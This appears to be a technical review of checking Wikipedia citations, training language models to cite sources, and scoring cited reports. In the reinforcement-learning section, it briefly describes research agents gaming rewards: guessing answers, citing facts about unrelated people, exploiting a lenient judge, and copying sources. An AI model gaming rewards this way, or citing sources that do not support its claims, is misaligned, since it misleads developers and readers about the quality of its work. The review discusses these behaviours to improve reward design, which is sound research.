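The paper gives the total as 136 cases, but the percentages fit 126 better. In 30 percent of the cases, the page fully supported the claim after all. GPT-4o-mini probably missed such support less often, because it read whole sources rather than single passages. But it could select only three sentences, and it saw the scraped text rather than the page itself.

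These checks can't show how many of the unsupported claims are false. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes the same problem in a comparison between Wikipedia and WikiCrow, an AI system that writes encyclopedia articles. The graders' category "cited and unsupported" included both false statements and true ones that cited the wrong source, so the researchers then had to inspect every reported error by hand to separate them. Kamoi and colleagues believe that many of the unsupported claims in WiCE are true, though they didn't check them against other sources.

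### How much text a citation covers

PeopleProfiles compares a source with the sentence that carries the citation, but editors often cite once for a whole paragraph. Wikipedia's page on citing sources allows a citation after the sentence or paragraph it supports. Its page on why most sentences should be cited recommends placing each citation directly after the material it supports, because someone may later rearrange the paragraph or assume that uncited sentences have no source.

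Walden and colleagues conclude that citation practice on Wikipedia often differs from its documented standards. That seems a little unfair to the editors, because Wikipedia's essay on when to cite, which the preprint uses as a standard, also allows one citation for a whole paragraph. The editors' practice instead departs from the assumption, common in research on language models, that every sentence that needs a source has its own citation.

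The assumption can bias the results in either direction. If an editor puts three citations at the end of a paragraph, and two of them are for earlier sentences, a checker will compare the last sentence with two pages that were never meant to support it. This makes Wikipedia look worse. But PeopleProfiles also leaves out every body sentence without a citation, and some of these have no source at all. Walden and colleagues suspect that support would be lower if they could include all the sentences that need a source. They may well be right, but they did not measure either effect.

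*Fine-Grained Citation Span Detection for References in Wikipedia* (Fetahu, Markert and Anand, 2017) examines how often a citation covers more or less than one sentence, using 509 pairs of a paragraph and a web or news citation from 134 articles. The first author read each source and marked which parts of the paragraph it covered. A second person repeated a tenth of the work and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84.

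| Text covered by the citation | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| up to half a sentence | 9% |
| more than half a sentence, up to one | 63% |
| more than one sentence, up to two | 16% |
| more than two sentences, up to five | 9% |
| more than five sentences | 2% |

In one paragraph about the 2008 US Open tennis tournament, a single citation covered seven sentences. Some citations covered nonadjacent sentences. In 3.7 percent of cases, the source also covered text after the citation mark.

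Fetahu and colleagues counted text as covered if the source supported it, so these figures don't distinguish a citation meant for half a sentence from one that was meant for the whole sentence but supports only half. Some of the 9 percent in the top row may therefore be citations that partly failed. The figures also exclude citations that didn't fit the paragraph at all.

A program that always selects the whole sentence containing a citation finds, on average, 84 percent of the text that the citation covers, but it also includes unrelated text equal to 35 percent of the covered words. Selecting everything back to the previous citation or the start of the paragraph finds 94 percent, but the unrelated text is then longer than the covered text. Fetahu and colleagues trained a model that did better than the one-sentence rule on very short spans and on spans of one to two sentences. It did worse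 overall, with an F1 of 0.75 against 0.82, because most citations cover about one sentence, which the simple rule handles well.

Volunteers who build citation checkers for Wikipedia face the same choice. One of them describes two approaches in use on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker for Wikipedia's software. Some tools take all the text between a citation and the previous one, and others use a language model to identify which claims the citation is meant to support.

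### Comparison with WiCE and SIDE

In WiCE, 25.9 percent of subclaims have no support, compared with 29.5 percent in PeopleProfiles, but this similarity is not independent confirmation of the PeopleProfiles result. WiCE leaves out sentences that an entailment model had classified as fully supported, while PeopleProfiles has no such filter. If the two studies applied the same standard, PeopleProfiles should have a clearly lower share of unsupported claims than WiCE, but its share is higher.

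A rough calculation shows how much the support rates in WiCE and PeopleProfiles may differ. In WiCE, 19 percent of the sentences were removed because they had only one fact or more than six, and 16 percent passed all the filters. The entailment model classified the other 65 percent or so as fully supported. If it was right about all of them, about 87 percent of the sentences with two to six facts have full support. The true figure must be lower, because Kamoi and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak model. Even so, fewer than half of the single facts in PeopleProfiles have full support, and a whole sentence should be harder to support than one fact.

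The difference in standards probably explains much of this gap. WiCE's annotators could compare a sentence with all of its cited web pages together, while the PeopleProfiles prompt contains one source at a time. WiCE also keeps the text surrounding each claim, so nobody had to add details that then needed their own evidence. In a sample from WiCE, about 53 percent of the supported or partly supported subclaims required the reader to infer something from the source, so the labels depend heavily on individual judgment.

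SIDE's human evaluation can't show how often Wikipedia's citations support its claims, because it covered only citations that the system had scored below its own suggestion. Petroni and colleagues showed crowd workers 2,016 claims, each with the existing source and SIDE's suggestion. For the 10 percent of citations that SIDE scored lowest, workers preferred its suggestion 70 percent of the time. In a separate test on suspicious citations, 43 Wikipedia users made 106 choices. They picked the existing source in 16 percent of cases and SIDE's in 26 percent, and in many of the others they would have used neither.

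The SIDE crowd workers also disagreed with each other a great deal, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.11 on whether a passage contained enough evidence. In WiCE, five workers who had passed a qualification task labelled each development and test example, and alpha was 0.62. The statistics aren't directly comparable, but a share of supported claims based on the SIDE workers' answers would clearly be much less reliable than one based on WiCE's labels.

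### Finding the supporting sentences

Wikipedia editors rarely give a page number or quote the relevant passage when they cite a source, according to Wikimedia's *Citation Location Needed*, a 2026 conference talk about the English and French editions. A reader or search system checking a claim therefore has to find the relevant part of the source first.

Walden and colleagues tested this on the 264 articles of the PeopleProfiles test set. They gave each system a claim and measured recall at 5, the share of evidence sentences that appeared among its first five results. BM25, a standard method, matches words and gives rare words more weight. Stella represents each sentence as a list of numbers, so it can match sentences with similar meanings but different words. ReasonRank, a language model trained to reason about relevance, then reorders the ten best results.

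| System | Opening claims, evidence in the article body | Body claims, evidence in the cited page |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 56% | 68% |
| Stella | 65% | 81% |
| Stella, reordered by ReasonRank | 72% | 87% |

Body claims are easier than opening claims, probably because they're detailed and share more wording with their sources. An opening claim may sum up a whole career in a few words. In a third test, which was harder still, systems received a general request for a person's life story and had to search all of that person's sources for the evidence. The first 100 results from Stella contained only 64 percent of it.

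Some claims need two or three sentences of evidence. Suppose an article claims that the architect of the Tarnwick library was born in York. The source names Edith Moss as the architect in one sentence and gives her birthplace much later, in a sentence that doesn't mention the library. A search for the claim will probably find the first sentence and miss the second. Recall falls steeply in such cases:

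| Evidence sentences needed | Opening claims: BM25 | Opening claims: BM25 and ReasonRank | Body claims: BM25 | Body claims: BM25 and Rank1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 91% | 86% | 91% |
| 2 | 53% | 66% | 66% | 75% |
| 3 | 27% | 36% | 48% | 59% |

The figures for body claims come from the preprint, which used Rank1, another reasoning model. When a body claim in the preprint needed more than one evidence sentence, those sentences were on average 8.7 sentences apart, so searching for longer passages would be of limited help.

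For opening claims with three evidence sentences, most of the loss in recall happened in the BM25 word search, before ReasonRank reordered the results. ReasonRank could only reorder the ten sentences that BM25 found, and those contained just 39 percent of the evidence. It put nearly all of that evidence, 36 percent of the total, in the first five places. Walden and colleagues take the fall as a sign that even the best reordering models need to reason better across sentences, but these figures don't really support that for recall. Results for Stella by number of sentences would be a better test, but the paper doesn't give them.

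These scores also depend on taking GPT-4o-mini's choice of sentences as correct. If a source gives the year of the fire twice and a system picks the mention that GPT-4o-mini didn't, the system loses credit. WiCE reduces this problem by accepting any of the sets of sentences that its annotators chose. On that looser measure, people scored an F1 of about 91 for whole claims, while the best model in the 2023 paper scored 67. Missed evidence also leads to wrong verdicts. When Kamoi and colleagues gave their entailment model the sentences that people had chosen, its accuracy on whole claims rose from 80 to 84 percent.

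### Human citations as labels

Researchers often treat the page an editor cited as the correct source for a sentence, because Wikipedia provides millions of these pairs of sentences and sources for free. Petroni and colleagues trained SIDE's verification model to score an editor's source above other pages from a search, although they assumed that some of the editors' sources were poor.

The model still learned something useful. It was tested on a mix of citations from featured articles, which editors select for their quality, and citations that editors had tagged as failing verification. At a threshold that caught 15 percent of the tagged citations, about 90 percent of the citations it flagged were tagged, even though its training data contained no tagged examples. But part of the test was easy, because many tagged citations lead to a general page, such as a newspaper's home page. A program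 that only counted the parts of the web address did surprisingly well.

Training can tolerate a lot of random error, but some errors in Wikipedia's citations follow a pattern. For example, facts taken from a book will often lack support if the training data include only web pages, and adding more data of the same kind won't correct this.

Treating Wikipedia's citations as correct labels can distort a test. If a researcher labels 1,000 claims "supported" because each has a citation, but 295 of them have no support, a perfect checker will score 70.5 percent and a program that always answers "supported" will score 100 percent. Search tests can count good sources as wrong, because they accept only the page the editor cited. SIDE ranked the editor's source first in nearly half of the cases, and Petroni and colleagues point out that its other first choices weren't necessarily bad.

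Newer citations may need more caution because some editors now write with language models. Wiki Education, which supports Wikipedia assignments at universities, examined articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that only 7 percent of them had fake sources, but more than two-thirds contained text that wasn't in the cited source. Without the same check on articles written by people, these figures don't show that the flagged articles were worse than others. At the error rate found in PeopleProfiles, an article with ten cited claims would have at least one unsupported claim 97 percent of the time, if the errors were independent.

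An editor's citation is good evidence that the cited page is about the right subject, but much weaker evidence that it contains every fact in the sentence. Such citations are a reasonable starting point for training data, but to build a test set, people need to read the sources, along with the neighbouring sentences and any other citations nearby. On Wikimedia Phabricator, the developer of a prototype that uses a small language model to check Wikipedia's sources reports starting a separate dataset to evaluate such models.

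## How are models trained to write text with citations?

Developers can teach a language model to cite by example or by reward. In supervised training, they give it texts with good citations, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make those texts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own texts, a program scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A source-linked corpus can supply the examples for supervised training and help train the search systems and judges that these methods often need.

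### Four training tasks from one record

Take the sentence about the Tarnwick library again: "The library opened in 1931 and burned down in 1968". Its editor cited a web page after "1931" and a book after "1968". From this one record in MegaWika 2, a developer can make training examples for four tasks. (The examples are in English for convenience, but the offsets apply only to the French original.)

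| Task | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cited sentence | the article's title, the preceding sentences and the web page's text | "The library opened in 1931 [1]" |
| Finding a source | "Tarnwick: The library opened in 1931" | the web page, out of all the pages in the corpus |
| Placing citations | the paragraph without its citations | the positions after "1931" and "1968" |
| Judging support | "The library opened in 1931" and the web page's text | "supported" |

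In the writing task, the character offset shows where the target should end. If the target were the whole sentence, the model would learn to give the date of the fire from a page that doesn't mention it. Similarly, a model that has to produce "opened in 1931" from an error message learns to state facts that its source lacks. Keeping only examples with a text quality label of 4 or 5 removes most of these cases.

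For the search task, the offset marks which part of the sentence to use as the query. The quality labels again help remove error messages, which would otherwise count as correct answers. Many dead links return nearly the same text, so no search system could match each one to its sentence.

A model can learn where to place citations from the article alone, so a citation to a book is as useful as one to a web page, and the quality labels aren't needed. The `citations_needed` field adds places where an editor thought a source was missing. Sentences with neither a citation nor this mark are less reliable examples, since they may still have a source. A developer could relabel them with an LLM judge, and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, includes a prompt for this. Under that prompt, a sentence needs a citation if it introduces a concrete factual claim, such as a number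 or a comparison, but not if it is a transition, repeats the question or sums up claims that already have citations.

The fourth task is the hardest to set up because the record has no label for whether the cited page supports the sentence. A developer can assume that it does and use some other page as a counterexample. But if the other page is about an unrelated subject, the model only has to learn to recognise the topic. Pages that share many words with the sentence are better counterexamples, and human labels are better still. For the first MegaWika, Barham and colleagues had crowd workers rate 2,500 examples for how strongly the source supports the answer to a question about the passage. That is enough to test a model that judges support, but it is a small training set.

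One stated purpose of MegaWika 2 is to train language models, but the only model Barham and colleagues train in their paper is the one that assigns the text quality labels. The first MegaWika and WebBrain have been used more for training language models.

### Models trained on MegaWika and WebBrain

With the first MegaWika, Barham and colleagues trained a search system to find the cited page for a Wikipedia passage. They started from mDPR, a multilingual search model that compares texts as lists of numbers, much as Stella does. An existing version had learned from questions and answers. They kept its design and training process and changed only the data, using up to 50,000 examples per language. Both versions then searched about 72 million source passages:

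| Cited source is among the first | Existing mDPR | mDPR trained on MegaWika |
|---|---|---|
| 10 results | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| 100 results | 11.7% | 33.6% |
| 1,000 results | 18.5% | 48.6% |

(The paper calls these figures precision. With one right answer per query, precision over 1,000 results couldn't exceed 0.1 percent, so they must be the share of queries for which the search found the cited source.)

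The new version found about three times as many sources, though it had been trained on the task used to test it. Its first 1,000 results still missed more than half of the cited sources. Some of those sources probably don't support the passage that cites them, so a search for the passage is unlikely to find them.

Barham and colleagues' second experiment was on question answering in 11 languages. A program had generated the questions from Wikipedia passages, and many were poor. They trained two models on the questions, kept only those that at least one of these models or a third model trained on English answered correctly, and repeated the process. A model trained on the data from the first round gave exactly the right answer to 73.1 percent of the questions in XQuAD, a multilingual test. After the third round, the figure was 78.1 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for the standard method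 of training on translated questions.

That is a good result for noisy, automatically generated data. But it has little to do with citations, because the models looked for answers in the Wikipedia passages, not the cited pages. The filter may also have favoured questions like those in the test, since the English-trained model had learned from SQuAD, the dataset that XQuAD was translated from.

WebBrain is closer to the writing task. Qian and colleagues trained a system called ReGen to write the introduction of a Wikipedia article from up to five passages, with citation marks. Sentences that matched none of the passages got the mark "[0]", so the model could learn to show that a sentence had no source. ReGen minimises the usual loss for supervised training:

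L = −Σ log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, x)

Here *x* is the input, which contains the article's title and the passages, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the real introduction. The loss is low when the model gives each of these tokens a high probability. In an earlier warm-up stage, ReGen was trained to write one cited sentence from one reference, which is almost the same as the first task in the table above.

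Qian and colleagues compared the output with the real introductions. ROUGE-L measures shared wording. The triple score is the share of relations in the output, such as "library, opened in, 1931", that also occur in the real introduction.

| System | ROUGE-L | Triple score |
|---|---|---|
| BART, a language model without references | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| BART with references | 28.6 | 17.4 |
| ReGen with references | 30.1 | 19.4 |
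| ReGen with passages from its own search | 22.0 | 13.7 |

References helped a great deal, and ReGen's warm-up added a little more. Most of the gain in the triple score disappeared when the system had to find its own passages, even though its search returned a correct passage in the top five results about 75 percent of the time. None of the paper's automatic measures checks whether the cited passage supports the sentence, so a model that cited the wrong passage after every sentence could score just as well.

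### Supervised training on cited answers

Newer methods often start with a model that can already answer questions and teach it to add citations. Asking for citations in the prompt is simpler, but it tends to make the answers worse. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about long documents. GPT-4o rated each answer for correctness, including how fully it covered the question. GPT-4o's own answers scored 78.2 without citations and 69.4 with them, while Claude 3 Sonnet's score fell by less than a point.

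They also compared several ways of getting citations from GLM-4, a Chinese language model. Citation F1 combines citation recall and precision, and the last column shows how correct the answers are compared with answers written without citations.

| What GLM-4 does | Citation F1 | Correctness kept |
|---|---|---|
| reads the whole document and writes answer and citations together | 65.4 | 95% |
| reads only sentences found by a search and writes both together | 79.1 | 79% |
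| answers from the whole document, then looks through it for citations | 57.3 | 100% |
| answers from the whole document, then takes citations from passages found by a search | 65.8 | 100% |

The method with the best citations also gave the least correct answers. When it summarised government reports, its citation F1 was 91.1, but it kept only 44 percent of the correctness. A model given a few dozen sentences from a report can cite them accurately but can't summarise the rest.

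Zhang and colleagues therefore used the last method to build their training data. Given a long document, GLM-4 first writes a question and an answer. A search then uses the answer's sentences to find relevant 128-token passages, and GLM-4 adds citations to these passages. GLM-4 next picks out the supporting sentences within and around each cited passage. A filter discards any answer in which fewer than 20 percent of the statements have citations, on the assumption that the model wrote too much of it from memory. The resulting dataset, LongCite-45k, has 44,600 questions with cited answers, based on documents of up to 128,000 tokens.

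In each training example, the model receives a question and a document with numbered sentences. It is trained to write the answer, with the numbers of the supporting sentences after each statement. Zhang and colleagues trained two open models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on these examples and 76,000 ordinary conversations. Training took 18 hours on 32 processors.

The 8-billion-parameter model, LongCite-8B, reached a citation F1 of 72.0. The standard chat version of the same model scored 19.7 when prompted for citations, and GPT-4o scored 65.6. Part of the gain over the chat version comes from learning the format, since small models often produced malformed citations or none at all. LongCite-8B also cited shorter pieces of text than GPT-4o, averaging 85 tokens compared with 220, so a reader has less to check. When Zhang and colleagues rated anonymised answers to one set of questions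 by hand, LongCite-8B also scored higher than GLM-4, the model that had produced its training data, with an F1 of 82.6 compared with 60.2.

After training, adding citations no longer made the answers worse. As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on the same questions and answers with the citations taken out. The control scored 67.6 for correctness, and LongCite-8B scored 71.7. After comparing answers by hand, they concluded that the model trained with citations made up less and drew on the whole document, whereas the control relied too much on the beginning. A plausible reason is that the model can tell from the sentence numbers in its own answer which parts of the document it has already covered.

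### Rewards from removing the cited text

LongCite's training data is only as good as GLM-4's citations. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) improves a model's citations without labels from people or another model. If a statement depends on a cited sentence, the model should assign the statement a much lower probability when that sentence is removed. If the cited sentence is enough to support the statement, the probability should stay high when everything else is removed.

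Let *C* be all the text in the model's input, *E* the cited sentences and *r* the statement. The reward has two parts:

- Probability drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)
- Probability hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

When they are added together, log p(r | C) cancels out:

Reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose a model gives "The library opened in 1931" a probability of 0.5 with the whole document, 0.05 without the cited sentence, and 0.4 with the cited sentence alone. (Real probabilities for whole sentences are usually far lower.) With natural logarithms, the drop is 2.30, the hold is −0.22 and the reward is their sum, 2.08. If the model had cited a sentence about the town's bridges, removing that sentence would leave the probability at 0.5, and keeping only that sentence might lower it to 0.05. The reward would then be −2.30.

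The calculation can go wrong when the document contains repeated information. If two sentences give the year, removing one barely lowers the probability, so citing both gets a higher reward than citing just one. The calculation can also go wrong when the model can already answer without the document. If the probability is 0.45 without the cited sentence and 0.48 with only that sentence, a good citation gets a reward of just 0.06.

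Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. In the first, LongCite-8B writes an answer, then software samples ten alternative citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. This requires no training, but every answer takes longer. In the second, they trained the model on pairs of identical answers, one with its original citations and one with the improved ones. The training method, SimPO, raises the probability of the improved version relative to the original. They used only 2,000 documents and questions for this training.

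| System | Citation F1 | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| choosing the best of ten | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| training on pairs | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| both | 79.1 | 94.7 |

They reran LongCite-8B, so its score differs slightly from the one in the original paper. Training hardly changed correctness, which went from 69.6 to 69.8. The gain from training was largest on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, which many models will have seen in training. So prior knowledge, though a problem in principle, didn't prevent the method from working there.

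The improved citations in the training pairs tended to be a little longer than the originals, so the model could learn simply to cite more. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the original citations until both versions were equally long. Without this step, precision on HotpotQA was 62.9, compared with 82.3 with it and 77.9 before any training. When they trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, F1 on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 64.4 and the citations nearly doubled in length.

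### Reinforcement learning for research agents

A research agent searches the web, opens pages and then writes its answer. Developers often train such agents with a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward takes little compute to calculate, but an agent can earn it by guessing or by checking only half of the conditions in the question.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, added a reward for citations. Their training questions require several steps, such as identifying the architect of a library in order to find where that person was born. A language model splits each question into single facts with blanks for the unknown names. A fact counts if the agent's final response fills in the names, the cited pages support the completed fact, and a chain of other supported facts connects it to the final answer. The citation score *S* is the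 share of facts that pass all three tests. The agent writes several responses to each question, and the reward for each one is

R = (1 − α) · A + α · A · S / S_max

where *A* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, S_max is the highest citation score among the responses to that question, and α is 0.3. Suppose a question has five facts. A right answer with four supported facts earns 1 if no other response does better, and a right answer with two earns 0.85. A wrong answer earns 0 however well the agent cites. The training algorithm then raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the others.

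Zhang and colleagues trained models of 4 and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 questions. The table shows the larger model's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions. The last two columns cover a subset of questions that all three versions could answer, with an average of 10.1 facts each.

| Training | Accuracy | Facts the cited pages support | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised only | 20.5% | 6.2 | 3.8 |
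| plus a reward for the answer | 18.9% | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| plus a reward for answer and citations | 24.8% | 6.6 | 4.3 |

With the answer-only reward, the agent cited less and supported fewer facts than before. The citation reward reversed this and also led to more right answers, perhaps because having to support every fact exposes candidate answers that fail one of them. The benefit extended to long reports, which the agents had not been directly trained to write. On DeepResearch Bench, the comprehensiveness score was 39.8 with the citation reward and 36.1 without it.

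Giving citations too much weight cancelled part of the gain. These are the smaller model's results on BrowseComp and on GAIA, another set of research questions:

| Weight of the citation reward (α) | BrowseComp | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 41.1% |
| 0.1 | 13.0% | 46.3% |
| 0.3 | 17.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.5 | 17.0% | 42.4% |

Zhang and colleagues think that a large weight distracts the model from finding the right answer. Rewarding citations in wrong answers did more damage, lowering BrowseComp accuracy from 17.5 to 13.3 percent. When they dropped the requirement that facts connect to the final answer, the agent learned to earn points by supporting facts about unrelated people and places.

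The reward doesn't penalize an agent for putting a citation after the wrong sentence, because the judge compares each fact with the text of all the cited pages together. Zhang and colleagues checked the judge by hand on 164 facts and agreed with 95.1 percent of its verdicts, but that check didn't test whether citations were attached to the right sentences either.

Long reports have no single right answer to reward. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, instead gave a judge a list of criteria for each question. The judge scores each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the main reward is

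S = Σ (weight × score) / Σ (positive weights)

Before training, a language model uses web search results to write the first criteria for judging reports. A criterion that describes something undesirable has a negative weight. During training, the model compares the agent's latest reports and adds new criteria, and the software keeps those that best distinguish good reports from bad ones. Smaller rewards encourage the agent to use correct formatting, search, and cite sources that support its claims.

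Shao and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 16,000 examples of research by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. The second stage raised the average score on four sets of long-form questions from 53.9 to 65.6. The largest gain, from 72.3 to 88.3, was on questions about scientific papers, where the score includes citation recall and precision. But this stage combined a citation reward with other rewards, so the gains don't show how much the citation reward contributed.

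The changing criteria can also discourage an agent from copying its sources word for word. Copying raises citation precision because a copied sentence always has support, so a fixed entailment test would keep rewarding it. Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of behaviour that a new negative criterion can penalise.

An agent can also exploit a lenient judge. The precision prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* accepts a source if it supports "some key points" of the statement. If a developer used that prompt as the only citation reward, an agent would get full credit for a sentence about the library's opening date and the fire even if the cited page gave only the opening date. Discouraging this would require a separate reward for citation recall.

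### Wikipedia as training and test data

Wikipedia's drawback as a source of examples is that language models have already been trained on it. Barham and colleagues note that it is in the training data of every large language model whose data is known, and that some developers use it again in a final stage of training. A model asked to write about a well-known library from three cited pages may instead reproduce the Wikipedia article from memory. A test would then give it a high score for using sources it had ignored. Training on such examples would also do little to teach it to use the sources, because it could predict the target text without them.

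Models have probably read less of the cited pages. Barham and colleagues found only 1.4 million of MegaWika 2's 87 million distinct web addresses in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages for training language models. But FineWeb-Edu is only one such collection, and they compared the addresses exactly as written, so they may have missed some matches.

To avoid testing a model on text it was trained on, researchers usually use articles created after its training data ends. MegaWika 2 gives each article's creation date, but its text dates from May 2024, so a model trained on data from 2025 may have been trained on all of it. Even in a newer dump, a new article may contain old material. A new French article may be a translation of an English one from 2010, and a new article about an old library mostly contains facts long available elsewhere. Articles about recent events are safer. For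 older articles, comparing two monthly dumps would show which sentences are new. The date of the latest edit is less useful because that edit may have only corrected a comma.

Overlap between training and test sets is easier to fix. Splitting by article keeps overlapping excerpts together, but articles on the same subject in different languages often share facts and sources. For their citation search test, Barham and colleagues removed from the training data every article that Wikipedia links to a test article in another language. Developers can do the same with MegaWika 2's `cross_lingual_links` field. This doesn't catch two articles in the same language that cite the same page, such as one on an architect and one on her library. For the writing and judging tasks, developers should probably also keep such articles on the same side of the split.

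AI-written text is harder to remove, and splitting by date can make the problem worse. The newest articles are the least likely to be in a model's training data, but they are also the most likely to contain text from a language model. A developer who trains on them may teach one model the citation errors of another. The first MegaWika should contain very little AI-written text because its dumps date from March to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. One reasonable plan is to train on old articles and test on a small number of new ones that people have checked against their sources.

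Training on noisy citations also teaches a model to make claims that its sources don't support. In a sample from the first MegaWika, crowd workers found the event described in the passage on only 48.2 percent of the cited pages. Suppose an article states that Edith Moss designed the Tarnwick library, but the cited page doesn't name the architect. The loss is lower if the model writes "Edith Moss" anyway, so training encourages it to recall or guess names and then add a citation.

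Even a simple filter can reduce this problem. On one set of questions, *LongCite*'s 9-billion-parameter model had a precision of 78.1 when trained with a rule that discards answers with few citations, and 71.2 without it. For Wikipedia, a developer could go further and have an entailment model or LLM judge check each subclaim, then cut the unsupported ones from the target. The checker's mistakes would then enter the training data. If the checker mostly accepts sentences worded like their sources, the filtered examples will teach the model to copy.

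## How is a whole generated report scored?

As ALCE's copied search results showed, an answer can have near-perfect citations and still leave out most of what the reader needs. Citation recall, despite its name, covers only the claims that the text makes. Suppose a councillor asks how the fire at the Tarnwick library started and what the new building cost. A system returns five sentences about the library's opening in 1931, its architect and its number of floors, each citing a page that fully supports it. Citation recall and precision are both 1, even though the answer contains nothing about the fire or the cost.

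To catch this, someone has to write down what the report should have contained. Mayfield and colleagues based their 2024 framework, ARGUE (Automated Report Generation Under Evaluation), on that idea. It scores each sentence for its citations and the whole report for the information it covers.

### Requests, documents and nuggets

An ARGUE evaluation starts with a report request, which is much longer than a search query. The request describes who is asking and why, what the report must contain, and what the person already knows. It may also set limits such as a maximum length. A history teacher and a fire investigator who ask about the same fire should get different reports.

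Systems may cite only documents from a fixed collection, which gives every system the same sources and lets researchers compare systems tested years apart. The framework treats these documents as truthful, so the scores don't measure factual accuracy. The framework also can't score conclusions that a system draws itself and that no document states.

An assessor then writes the nuggets. A nugget is a question that a good report should answer, along with a list of acceptable answers and the documents that contain each one. The systems never receive the nuggets. A report gets credit for a nugget only if one of its sentences gives an acceptable answer and cites a document that the assessor listed for that answer.

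Two assessors would write different nuggets for the same request. Mayfield and colleagues therefore treat nuggets as opinions, much as people who test search engines treat judgments of a document's relevance. To keep one assessor's taste from lowering a system's score, they don't penalize a properly cited sentence that matches no nugget. A length limit discourages padding reports with such sentences.

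Answers to eight yes-or-no questions determine what happens to each sentence:

| What the sentence does | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| cites a document that doesn't support it | penalty |
| has a supporting citation but answers no nugget | none |
| has a supporting citation and answers a nugget | reward |
| has no citation and needs none | none |
| needs a citation, has none, and makes its claim for the first time | penalty |
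| needs a citation, has none, but repeats a claim | none |
| says that some information is missing, and no nugget confirms this | penalty |
| says that some information is missing, and a nugget confirms this | reward |

The last two rows are for requests that the collection can't fully answer. An assessor can write a nugget with no answers, and a system then earns credit for reporting that the answer is missing instead of inventing one.

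Precision is the number of rewarded sentences divided by the total number of rewarded or penalized sentences. Recall is the share of nuggets that the report answers. Each nugget counts only once, even if the report repeats it.

### The highest-grossing films

In the paper's example, a Hollywood reporter is writing about *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame*. The reporter wants to know when each film held the record for highest-grossing film, and what the studios did to bring audiences back. The assessor wrote five nuggets:

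| Nugget question | Example of an accepted answer | Did the generated report answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| When did *Avatar* first take the record? | 2010 | no |
| When did *Endgame* take it? | July 2019 | yes |
| What did the studio do to *Endgame*? | added six minutes of footage | yes |
| When did *Avatar* retake the record? | 2021 | no |
| What event led to that? | a re-release in China | yes |

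The generated report has 16 sentences. Five earn a reward, eleven have no effect, and none earns a penalty, so precision is 5/5, or 1. Three of the five rewarded sentences are about the Chinese re-release and answer the same nugget, so the report answers only three of the five nuggets and recall is 3/5. The reporter asked for dates first, but the report leaves out two of the three dates despite its perfect precision.

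That perfect score also depends on generous rules for uncited sentences. Four of the eleven sentences that don't affect the score make claims that need a citation but have none. One says that the studio re-released *Endgame* with extra content. It isn't penalized, presumably because the next sentence makes much the same claim with a citation. If all four counted as failures, precision would be 5/9, or 0.56.

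The example also shows why each answer must be linked to its own documents. The assessor accepted 20 July 2019 with one document and 21 July 2019 with another, a difference that a footnote attributes to Taiwan time. A report earns credit for either date only if it cites the document matched to that date.

Mayfield and colleagues leave style and structure to other measures. A list of unconnected facts can therefore get full marks if each fact answers a nugget and has a good citation.

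### Sentence support

The framework doesn't prescribe exact metrics. Its main tests so far have been at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where the US standards agency NIST gives research teams the same task and documents, then judges their systems' output. In a 2024 pilot task in the NeuCLIR track, systems wrote English reports based on Chinese, Persian or Russian news. Four teams submitted 51 runs, each a system's complete set of answers. The *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) reports top citation precision scores of only about 0.3.

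A newer track, RAGTIME, measures sentence support. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the share of a report's sentences that are supported by their citations. Each citation must fully support the sentence by itself. Partial support counts as failure because the label doesn't show which part of the sentence is missing from the document.

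In the earlier four-claim example of citation recall, only claim 1 passes this test, so sentence support is 1/4, while citation recall is 3/4.

The measure encourages systems to write short sentences with one citation each. One team's short reports averaged 12.4 sentences and 12.4 citations. At the other extreme, a German team submitted reports that each counted as a single sentence, with about 10,700 characters and 50 citations. Such a report could pass only if every document it cited supported the whole report.

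### The RAGTIME reports

The RAGTIME collection has just over four million news articles from August 2021 to July 2024, a quarter each in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Thirteen teams took part, and the track received 61 report runs, 47 of them based on all four languages and 14 on English alone. In one sample request, an archaeologist leading an expedition wants to know the theories about how the Incas built Machu Picchu. For each request, systems had to write a short report of up to 2,000 characters and a long one of up to 10,000. Many reports went over the limit, and the organizers cut off the excess before scoring.

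People judged only the short reports because judging the long ones would have cost too much. NIST's assessors first read documents that the systems had cited or retrieved, and translated the useful facts into English. They turned these facts into nuggets, with an average of 16 questions per request. They then compared each report sentence with each document it cited, in the document's own language, and matched the sentences to the nuggets. About two in five sentences (9,485 of 24,399) mentioned at least one nugget.

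This procedure may undervalue later systems because the nuggets come from documents that the 2025 systems found. A new system that finds something important elsewhere in the collection may earn no credit for it.

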